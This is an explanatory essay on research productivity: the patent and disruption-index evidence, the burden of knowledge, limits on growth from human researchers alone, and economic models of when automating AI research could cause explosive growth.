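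Fort and colleagues also found that doubling a firm's research spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more in 2012–16. Returns within a firm are still diminishing, but less steeply than before. Finally, the researchers tested whether firms were patenting less for a given amount of research, using 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and sample. Only two showed a statistically significant long-run decline, but one of those was the simplest comparison, patents granted against research spending.

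The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. But the growth left over after accounting for patents and for the size and age of firms rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily, ending close to where it had started. The peak is partly an artefact, since the data on financial firms begin in 1992.

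Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest companies have become better at shutting out competitors. They also point out that American firms increasingly manufacture and book profits abroad, where their sales are missing from the data. Asterisk blames markets more directly, citing research in which less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

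The answer also affects how much machine researchers would help. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, adding many artificial researchers is the obvious remedy. But if the constraint lies in markets, many of the ideas those researchers produce might never raise output.

### How both papers could be right

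Most of these findings do not refute Bloom and colleagues, because they concern a different quantity. Fort and colleagues count new ideas per unit of research, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If λ is 1 and β is between 0 and 1, the first can rise while the second falls.

The stock of American patents has more than doubled since 1977, while patents per research dollar have risen by only 50%. Taken at face value, this puts β between 0 and 1, meaning that individual ideas haven't become harder to find, but increasing the stock by a constant percentage still takes more and more research.

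Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide β of 3.1 is much higher, but it is measured for productivity rather than patents. If 4% more patents go with 1% more productivity, which is roughly in line with the firm data, doubling productivity takes four doublings of the patent stock. If β for patents were 0.775 (a value chosen for the example), each doubling of the stock would make further percentage growth 1.7 times as hard. Four doublings would make it about 8.6 times as hard, which is also what a β of 3.1 implies for one doubling of productivity.

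This means that a healthy flow of patents can't by itself disprove Bloom and colleagues' claim that exponential growth is getting harder. It doesn't prove that the two studies agree, because a link within firms may not hold for a whole economy. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that their results show that more research brings more patents, but not that it makes a firm's patent stock grow at a faster rate.

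This assumes that a patent represents as much invention in 2016 as in 1977. If the average patent now represents half as much invention, the 1.5-fold rise becomes a fall. Fort and colleagues answer that citations from other firms' patents have also risen per research dollar, and that worse patents should have weakened the link between patents and productivity.

The second answer is less certain than it appears, because the link is between percentage changes. A firm with 100 patents needs ten more to expand its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs a hundred more. The link could therefore stay steady even if each patent contributed less. Asterisk also reports, from an earlier draft of the study, that the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen. Either the inventions have got worse or firms have found it harder to profit from them, and we can't tell which from share prices.

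### Picking out breakthroughs from their wording

A better test would ignore routine patents. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) identifies important patents by comparing their texts. A breakthrough's text should differ from those of earlier patents, because its inventor had to describe something new, and resemble those of later ones, because others took up the idea. Each patent's score is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones. To use made-up numbers, a patent with a similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones scores 3, while a routine improvement with 0.3 for both scores 1. According to Asterisk, the top 5% of patents includes those for the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food.

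The method suits long comparisons better than citations do, because nineteenth-century patents rarely cited other patents. Kelly and colleagues' record starts around 1840 and shows three waves of breakthroughs. The first came in the 1870s and 1880s with the telephone and electric light, the second in the 1920s and early 1930s with chemicals and plastics, and the third from the 1980s with computing, telecommunications and genetics. Innovation would have appeared to be accelerating to anyone who looked only at the upswing of one of these waves.

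The third wave also appears in Fort and colleagues' data. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell sharply, but ended higher than they started. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs dropped from 73% to 12%. Fort and colleagues think a new field brings a burst of ideas that later runs out, which would explain how returns can diminish within each field while overall progress stays steadier.

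However, the breakthrough count can't show whether patents in general have improved, because Fort and colleagues subtract each year's average score before ranking patents. The count shows how many patents stand out from others of their time, so it wouldn't change if every patent became equally less important.

### An index of disruption

The best-known evidence of decline comes from a 2023 study in *Nature*, in which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to examine whether new papers and patents replace the work they build on. Later authors should stop citing a paper's sources if the paper makes them obsolete, but keep citing both if it only extends the earlier research.

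The index uses later papers, usually those from the next five years, and sorts them into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose ten later papers are relevant. Five cite only the new paper, two cite it along with one of its references, and three cite only the references. The score is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3. It would be 1 if all ten had cited only the new paper, and −1 if all ten had cited it along with its references.

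Park, Leahey and Funk calculated disruption scores for 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero, according to Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study*. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the reported drop at around 90% across various disciplines.

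Even if these figures are right, the average could fall without disruptive work becoming rarer. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in which the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. That number matters more for growth than the average does, for the same reason that Huebner shouldn't have divided inventions by population. But the number of scientists has multiplied since 1965, so each highly disruptive paper now takes more scientists.

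The index can also give individual discoveries misleading scores. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes two teams that announced the same new particle on the same day in 1974, setting off what physicists call the November Revolution. Each team's paper cited the other, and later physicists cited both, so the formula counted each paper as a refinement of the other. That moved two of the most disruptive papers of the decade from the top 4% of scores to the bottom 1%. A newer measure, which compares a paper's place among earlier research with its place among later research, puts both in the top 7%.

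Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether. It is certainly a poor guide to how fast a technology improves, because work that refines earlier methods tends to score low. Engineers multiplied the number of transistors on a chip a millionfold, mostly through such work.

### Papers with no recorded references

The reported fall may also come largely from errors in the data. A paper with no references can't have anything in groups B or R, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in Park, Leahey and Funk's data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published charts of scores, but the averages included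 them.

Most of these records seem to be mistakes. Holst and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references, then checked the original documents. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

Such errors can create an apparent decline in disruption if they become less common over time. Suppose science never changes and every correctly recorded paper scores zero. If 30% of the early records lack their references and so score one, the early average is 0.30. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 3%, the average falls to 0.03, and disruption appears to have dropped by 90%.

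Holst and colleagues argue that something like this happened. When they removed every paper and patent with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also shuffled citations at random while keeping the number of references in each paper, and the scores declined almost exactly as they had in the real data.

*Nature* published their critique in August 2026, together with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. According to a summary by INSEAD, Park's business school, the three reran the analysis with their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model, and still found a significant decline, as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' database weren't research but items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which really do have no references.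 The original study had left these out.

This complaint has some merit. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), an earlier reply by the same three researchers, points out that about 22% of the papers in the critics' main database score 1, compared with 4.3% in the original data. But 4.3% is an average over the whole period. There were far fewer papers in the 1940s and 1950s, so a small number of bad records could have raised the average scores for those decades a great deal. Holst and colleagues' test on the original data also has a weakness, because it removes every paper with a score of 1, including the truly disruptive ones.

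The critics have softened their position too. Their preprint called data errors the hidden drivers of the decline, but the *Nature* version is titled "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to an announcement by their university in Brussels (VUB, 2026). Some decline probably did occur, but the figure of 90% is unreliable. Outsiders can't easily settle the remaining dispute, because the original study used a commercial database that its authors weren't allowed to share. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that the critics say they reconstructed the data anyway, and that Funk says they did it wrongly.

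### Longer reference lists

Even when the records are correct, another problem remains because authors now cite much more than they used to. Reference lists in the journal *Nature* have grown sevenfold in 60 years, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). A longer list is more likely to include some very famous work, and *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) shows how this pushes scores towards zero.

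If the paper that scored 0.3 had also cited a standard textbook that 90 unrelated papers cite, those 90 papers would belong to group R. The score would fall to 3 / 100, or 0.03, even though the paper's influence hadn't changed. In simulations of a growing scientific literature, scores declined as reference lists grew, and the decline reversed when the lists stopped growing.

*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) defends the index and recommends counting how many papers score above zero instead of averaging the scores. The textbook wouldn't affect this count, because the paper's score stays positive. The share of papers scoring above zero still fell, from nearly half to under a fifth. But a long reference list can turn a positive score negative. The more works a paper cites, the more likely someone citing it will also cite at least one of them, which moves that citation from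 group F to group B. Papers whose references are missing from the database also always count as positive. The recommended count is therefore better than the average, but it still has both problems in a milder form.

In a reanalysis of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Alexander Petersen and colleagues found that most of the decline in disruption vanished once they controlled for changes in citation practice. The Economist reports that they think disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues object that the sample starts after the steepest part of the decline and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which could exclude disruptive work. A small rise at the end of a short series is weak evidence of acceleration, though it counts against the idea that disruption is constantly declining.

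Patent data have a similar problem in their early years. Data that begin in 1976 omit references to older patents, so a patent from 1980 appears to build on very little earlier work and gets too high a disruptiveness score. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) corrects for this, extends the data to 2016, and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 2005.

### Where the measures agree and clash

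Wu and colleagues, including Park, Leahey and Funk, collected 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive, and the great majority found that it is. But many of the studies use the same index on overlapping databases, so the same errors could affect dozens of them.

Studies that don't rely on citation data are more informative. One found that the disruptive potential of American patents, judged from their wording, had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found similar declines for cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. Some of these declines may result from when the data start, because the first phone in a dataset has no recorded predecessors to resemble. There are exceptions, including a rise in disruption in AI research after 2014.

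Clancy's review for the OECD reports that the number of papers per author was stable through the twentieth century, so the number of papers grew mostly because there were more authors. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in science went to discoveries less than 20 years old, compared with about half today. In equal-sized samples of papers, the variety of phrases in titles grew for most of the period after 1900 but has shrunk since 2005.

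| Measure | Trend | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per research dollar, 1977–2016 | Up about 1.5-fold | Patents may have become less important |
| Breakthrough patents per research dollar, 1977–2011 | Up, then down, ending higher | Compares patents only with others of their time |
| Papers per author, twentieth century | Stable | Papers may contribute less |
| Average disruption score of papers, 1945–2010 | Down about 90% | Missing references and longer reference lists |
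| Number of highly disruptive papers, 1965–2020 | Stable | Same doubts about the scores |
| Nobel prizes for discoveries under 20 years old | From nearly 90% to about half | Committees may simply wait longer |

Simple counts of papers and patents have kept pace with research effort. Measures of paper quality mostly suggest that the average paper now contributes less, while measures of patent quality suggest no such decline for patents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci et al., 2026) also concludes that measures of research productivity don't move together. Publications per researcher have risen sharply, lately with help from AI, but novelty and breakthroughs show no similar gain.

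Studies that analyze the wording of the same American patents reach different conclusions. One finds a steep fall in disruptive potential, and another finds a surge in breakthroughs after 1980. Both can be correct, because the first describes the average patent and the second describes exceptional ones. A large increase in minor patents would lower the average without reducing the number of breakthroughs.

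The number of important papers has stayed stable while the number of scientists has grown. Philippon finds a similar pattern in productivity, which rises by equal amounts while research effort multiplies. Patents come closest to showing acceleration. Fort and colleagues find that the American patent stock has grown at an increasing rate since the 1970s, although research spending nearly tripled over the same period and productivity growth didn't speed up.

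### The burden of knowledge

If the average contribution is shrinking, the growth of knowledge may be a cause. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the growth models) argued in 2009 that newcomers have to learn much of what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they can either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field and work with people who know the rest.

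Jones found both responses in American patent data from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent grew from about 1.7 to 2.3, and the chance that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6% per decade.

Fort and colleagues note that he didn't connect these trends to output in the data. A later study of 308,000 American patents from 1977 to 2006, in Wu and colleagues' collection, found that accumulated knowledge reduces innovation overall. But it measures innovation by disruptiveness, so it isn't a fully independent test.

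Longer training also makes the research workforce older, and age itself may matter. A study of 12.5 million scientists, described in Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*, found that scientists become less likely to produce disruptive work as they age. The paper that each scientist cited most often usually dated from near the start of their career. After the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, American scholars began citing older papers than their British colleagues, who still had to retire at 65.

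Older scientists' breakthroughs may last longer, however. Wang (2026), in *Senior scientists' disruptive results "last longer"*, reports on a study of about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years. The chance that a paper would disrupt earlier work and not be displaced by later work rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after 40 years. These figures don't show that age makes people more inventive, because scientists who stay in research for 40 years are an unusual group, and a young researcher with a bold idea may invite a famous colleague to co-author the paper.

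The burden of knowledge looks real, but judging by Jones's figures, it seems to account for only part of the fall in research productivity. Inventors lose 0.6 years per decade, which adds up to three years over half a century, or a tenth of a 30-year career. Teams grew by about 1.3% a year. Even if they grew only because nobody could know enough alone, the two trends together would reduce research productivity by roughly 1.5% a year, compared with the 5.1% that Bloom and colleagues measure for the whole economy. Narrower training may also reduce productivity by hiding connections between fields, as Park, Leahey and Funk suggest, but nobody has reliably measured that loss.

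## How far human research alone could carry growth

If each researcher adds less to growth than researchers did a generation ago, growth can continue only while the number of researchers keeps rising. The American record since the Second World War is a fair guide to what might happen if machines remained tools and people kept doing all the research, as they did throughout that period.

### Growth since 1948

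Output per person in the United States grew about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000, according to Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*. The average across these periods is close to the 2% annual growth of the past 150 years, but growth has slowed. Over 25 years, people become 85% richer if growth is 2.5% a year, but only 42% richer if it is 1.4%.

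TFP slowed more abruptly. It grew by roughly 2% a year until 1973 and by well under 1% for the next two decades. TFP growth then surged, as Li (2026) of the San Francisco Fed shows for American business in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour | Growth in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 2005–22 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
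| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

A factory that adds a night shift gets more out of the same machines without new knowledge, so Li removes such changes from total factor productivity. Since early 2023, extra investment and heavier use of workers and machines have contributed 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth in output per hour, nearly double their contribution in 2005–22. Better technology contributed only 0.7 points, barely more than in the earlier period.

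The latest TFP figures are weaker still. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, TFP rose 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell 0.4% after adjusting for heavier use of labor and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly figures, which don't include this adjustment, show TFP growth of 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025 (FRED, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*). Growth in output per hour also slowed, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures reported in the Polish newspaper Parkiet (*W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, 2026).

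A few quarters of data are weak evidence because the agency often revises its estimates. In November it raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, as The Tribune reported. Economists at the regional Feds have instead estimated the probability that a period of fast growth has begun, using models in which productivity growth switches between a high and a low rate. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability for the end of 2025 at 57% based on output per hour, but 21% based on TFP. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* puts it at 25% for early 2026.

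Low odds don't rule out a boom. When the San Francisco economists ran their model on data only up to 1997, the results were inconclusive about a surge that, in hindsight, had already begun.

### Inventions that happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, gave the best-known pessimistic explanation of the slowdown in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional because so many inventions that changed daily life arrived together, including electric light, running water, the car and antibiotics. A country can make most of these changes only once. Running water can free a household from carrying water from a well only once, and passenger jets fly no faster today than in 1958.

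Gordon estimates that TFP grew about three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as it has since. He thinks computers changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and office work, and did little for food, housing or transport. On this view, the surge after 1996 came from offices replacing paper with computers and the web, and it ended when most had done so. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, likewise calls the computer age the only burst of growth since the 1970s. He points out that its gains came easily, because a researcher could use a search engine instead of a library.

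Gordon expected output per hour to grow only 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. It has grown faster so far, at 2.2% a year since late 2019, although that figure leaves out government, where measured productivity grows slowly. His larger argument is hard to test because any list of great inventions is made in hindsight. Someone predicting them in 1870 would have had little reason to include antibiotics. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, answers that better instruments keep opening new fields to science, as the microscope did for medicine.

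Other economists think the gains are real but missing from the statistics. For that to explain the slowdown since 2000, the missing gains would have to be very large. If output per person had kept growing at 2% a year, it would now be about 16% higher. Output per person is around $90,000, so the missing gains would have to be worth about $14,000 per person a year, or less if an ageing population caused part of the slowdown. They would also have to be in addition to whatever the statistics missed before 2000. Gordon argues that the statistics missed more in the past, because GDP figures didn't capture the full value of a child surviving an infection.

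A better objection is that the gains take time. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. The St. Louis Fed argues that artificial intelligence likewise pays off only after firms spend on new software, training and ways of working. This delay could explain Li's finding that the industries quickest to adopt AI have not, as a group, increased their contribution to productivity growth.

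Delay can't explain the whole record, though. Computers did raise growth after a long wait, for about nine years. Growth then fell back to the slow pace of the 1970s and 1980s, even though the number of researchers had more than doubled since the early 1970s.

### Growth from things that can't rise forever

Charles Jones divides American growth of about 2% a year since the 1950s among its sources to see how much of it could happen again. He calls the calculation rough.

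| Source | Contribution to yearly growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 points | Can't exceed 100% |
| More schooling | 0.5 points | Length of a working life |
| Talent and capital put to better use | 0.3 points | No misallocation left |
| Population growth | 0.3 points | None, while the population grows |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 points | Can't exceed 100% |

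Americans' schooling rose from about 4 years to 13 during the twentieth century, or slightly less than a year per decade. An extra year of school raises a worker's output by 5% to 7%, so each decade's increase in schooling added roughly 5%, or half a percentage point a year. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62%, largely because more women took paid jobs.

The estimate for misallocation is less certain. It comes from a study of what the economy gained when employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans. Another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at allocating resources, although at least two-thirds of that change may be measurement error.

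These three sources explain 1 point of growth, which leaves 1 point for new ideas. Jones assumes that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises incomes by a third of 1%, close to what a β of 3.1 implies. For new ideas to add 1 point of growth, research effort must have risen by 3% a year. The labour force grew by 1% a year, so the share of people doing research must have grown by the other 2%. The earlier *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) started instead from measured research effort, which had grown 4.2% a year, and found a slightly stronger effect of 0.38%.

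Once every source of growth that has a limit reaches it, only the 0.3 percentage points from population growth remain. At that rate, living standards would take more than 200 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. Jones gave central bankers much the same warning in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023).

Some of these sources have already begun to weaken. The shares of young Americans who finish high school and college levelled off in the 1990s, at around 85% and 33%. The number of American researchers grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003, but 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, growth in the number of researchers slowed from 4.1% to 2.8% between the same periods. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, with growth of 3.2% before 2003 and 3.0% after. It isn't clear how much the added researchers should count, because some Chinese research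 catches up with existing technology instead of extending it.

The weakest part of the calculation is the rising share of people in research, because official figures miss work such as starting a company. If the true share had not risen at all, research effort would have grown by 1% a year while ideas still added 1% a year to incomes, so each extra researcher would have three times the effect Jones assumes. Population growth of 1% a year could then sustain income growth of 1% a year, half the historical rate, instead of 0.3%.

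### If research effort stopped growing

Suppose that the world kept exactly today's number of effective researchers from now on. Nobody would lose a job, and research budgets would keep rising with wages. But advances would keep getting harder, so growth would slow every year. Solving the equation for growth with S held constant gives

g = g0 / (1 + β g0 t)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start and t is the number of years since. The formula is easier to follow upside down, because 1/g simply rises by β every year. At 1.5% growth, 1/g is about 67. With β at 3.1, it rises by 155 over 50 years, to 222, and 1/222 is 0.45%.

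The table shows the growth rate and, in brackets, the level of technology, which starts at 100. The middle column uses the β of about 1 that Callum Jones and colleagues suggest. The last column shows the case where ideas don't get harder to find.

| Years after effort stops growing | β = 3.1 | β = 1 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50% (100) | 1.50% (100) | 1.50% (100) |
| 10 | 1.02% (113) | 1.30% (115) | 1.50% (116) |
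| 25 | 0.69% (128) | 1.09% (138) | 1.50% (145) |
| 50 | 0.45% (147) | 0.86% (175) | 1.50% (212) |
| 100 | 0.27% (175) | 0.60% (250) | 1.50% (448) |

β matters a great deal here. People who lived through 50 years with β at 1 would see growth fall by less than half, a decline about as large as the one Americans have experienced since 1973.

### If the number of researchers fell

With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving without limit, though ever more slowly. If the number falls, technology approaches a ceiling. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) finds that if women have fewer than two children on average, living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero.

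A shrinking research force can do only a finite amount of work. If it shrinks by 1% a year, all the research people would ever do from now on would add up to 100 years of research at today's level (1 + 0.99 + 0.98 and so on). The last row of the table therefore gives the ceiling. With β at 3.1, technology would never get more than 75% better than it is now. Even if ideas didn't get harder to find, there would still be a ceiling, at about four and a half times today's level.

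A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. In 2015–20 the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 2.2 in India and 2.5 worldwide. The United Nations' 2024 projections put India below replacement and the world at about 2.2, falling below 2.1 around mid-century. World population is projected to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If the whole world then settled at 1.7, with generations 30 years apart, the population would shrink by about 0.7% a year. If β is 3.1 and technology was growing by 1.5% a year when the decline began, it would level off at 1.9 times where it stood then.

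Nobody can forecast birth rates that far ahead, and the outcome depends on small differences. In Jones's model, an average of 1.9 children per family leads to stagnation, while 2.2 leads to endless growth. He also finds that if governments wait too long, even the best available policy may no longer get the population growing again.

### Finding more researchers

For the next century or so, the share of people who do research matters more than the size of the population. Jones notes that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined. As poorer countries grow richer and educate more of their people, the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold.

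Jones estimates that a sevenfold rise in research effort would eventually make incomes 1.4 to 1.9 times as high as they would otherwise be. If half of that effect came within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher. That range may be too low. If the sevenfold rise were spread evenly over a century, research effort would grow by about 2% a year, which can sustain growth of around 0.6% with β at 3.1. Either way, the boost fades once the share of people in research stops rising, just as the boost from American schooling has begun to fade.

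Rich countries also waste talent. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. Children are more likely to become inventors if they grow up around inventors. Girls, children from poor neighbourhoods and children of some races get less of this exposure, even when they do equally well in maths. These gains would also end once talented people from every background had the same chance of becoming researchers.

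A country that trains its researchers better instead of adding more is unlikely to escape these limits. If every researcher gets 20 years of education, each is more productive than an untrained person by a fixed amount, which doesn't grow from one generation to the next. For training to drive lasting growth, a student whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of this.

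Reforming institutions could also help. Ritter writes that the White House science office seems to blame the slowdown on problems at universities and the federal agencies that fund science. Such problems may well waste researchers' time, but they can't be the main cause of falling research productivity, because it fell just as steeply in computer chips, where Bloom and colleagues counted research by companies.

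If reforms made every researcher 50% more productive, which would be remarkable, the level of technology would end up 14% higher than otherwise, given a β of 3.1 (1.5 to the power 1/3.1). Spread over 50 years, that would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Growth would rise most at the start and then return to its old rate.

Spending more on research is also worthwhile. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal nondefence research adds $2 to $5 to GDP over the following three decades, after discounting future gains. That is an excellent return, but it doesn't imply much faster growth. If the government spent an extra 0.3% of GDP on such research every year, GDP would end up roughly 0.6% to 1.5% higher, or somewhat more without the discounting. Even a 1.5% gain, spread over 30 years, adds only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

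Jones's upper estimates for new researchers abroad and for women, plus the quarter-point from reform, add up to growth of about 1% a year. The true total is probably lower, because the estimates partly overlap. People could therefore keep living standards rising for several more generations, though probably more slowly than in the past. A lasting acceleration is much less likely, because the number of researchers would have to grow faster and faster while the population that supplies them levelled off.

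## When machines that improve machines would accelerate innovation

In Kremer's model of a farming world, better technology increased the number of human researchers. It no longer does, but it could increase the number of machine researchers. If better software lets each one run on less computing power, the same chips can run more of them, and they can then improve the software again. But each improvement may also make the next one harder, so this loop may or may not accelerate innovation.

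### Good's argument and the step it skips

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed each machine could in turn build a more capable successor.

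Machines that design better successors don't necessarily produce an explosion, though. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the previous one. Each successor is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first machine.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones re-examined Good's claim with a simple model, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. A machine's capability, A, grows at a rate that depends on the capability it already has. Leaving out constants, the model is

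dA/dt = A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the improvement per year. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of A^(−β). As with a constant number of human researchers, growth is steady if β is zero, accelerates if β is negative and fades if β is positive. With β at 0.5, for example, a machine 100 times as capable as the original improves at only a tenth of the original's percentage rate.

Good's argument therefore needs β to be zero or less, and nearly every estimate for human research is above zero.

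### More machine researchers on the same chips

This equation leaves out a large advantage of software, which is that anyone with enough chips can run many copies of it. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing, and let C stand for the amount of computing. If machines do all the research, research effort is C × A. Putting this into the ideas production function gives

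g = δ (C A)^λ A^(−β) = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

The improvement per year is the growth rate times A, so it is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). With a fixed amount of computing, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. This is the growth models' test with k equal to 1, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of machine researchers.

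The table shows how the growth rate changes each time A doubles, with λ at 1.

| β | Research effort constant | Machine researchers multiply with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | Falls 13% | Rises 74% |
| 1 | Falls 50% | No change |
| 3.1 (American economy) | Falls 88% | Falls 77% |

β no longer has to be zero or less for growth to accelerate. It only has to be smaller than λ.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the same threshold using a single number, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1 and fades when r is below 1. The ratio is convenient because historical data usually show λ/β more clearly than either exponent alone.

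The further a technology is above the threshold, the faster it takes off. If efficiency starts out growing 20% a year, the equation reaches infinity in about six years when λ − β is 0.8 and in a century when λ − β is 0.05. The slower acceleration would be hard to notice for decades.

The threshold covers only diminishing returns, one of the four obstacles that Chan and colleagues list. The others are shortages of data or of computing for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time. The equation includes chips only for running machine researchers, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers might avoid this by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests, but nobody has settled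 how far that works.

The equation may also underestimate what machines could do. Ord notes that it describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the machine researchers become cheaper but no cleverer. A real AI system could work on making them both cheaper and cleverer.

### Four loops in one economy

The number of machine researchers depends on chips as well as software. Better chips can run more of them, and a richer economy can buy more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these effects in a four-sector model. One sector improves AI software, one improves chips, and one does general research for the rest of the economy. The fourth produces goods and services, and part of that output pays for more chips.

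Machines do a share f of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. Growth is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA / ((1 − α) βA) > 1

The letters Y, S, H and A stand for production, software research, hardware (chip) research and general research. Each β measures how quickly research in that sector gets harder, with λ set to 1, and 1 − α is labour's share of income.

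The condition can be understood as a chain reaction. Suppose the number of machine workers doubles, and machines do half the tasks in software research. Research effort then rises by half a doubling, or 1.41-fold. If βS is 1, the software becomes 1.41 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 1.41 times as many machine workers. The first doubling has caused another half a doubling through software alone.

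Chip research works the same way. General research acts less directly, because it raises technology, which raises output, which pays for chips. Each 1% gain in technology eventually raises output by more than 1%, since a richer economy also builds more factories and equipment. This is why the last term includes the labour share. Automated production adds to output directly.

The sum is therefore the number of further doublings that each doubling of the machine workforce causes. If it is below 1, the doublings eventually die out, while above 1 they continue to cause more.

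The historical estimates put βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. With βS at 1 and a labour share of 0.6, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5 fH + 0.54 fA > 1

A task in chip research counts five times as much as one in production and about nine times as much as one in general research. The table gives the sum for several kinds of automation.

| Tasks that machines do | Sum |
|---|---|
| 13.3% of the tasks in every sector | 1.00 |
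| 20% of chip research and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All production and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All general research and nothing else | 0.54 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

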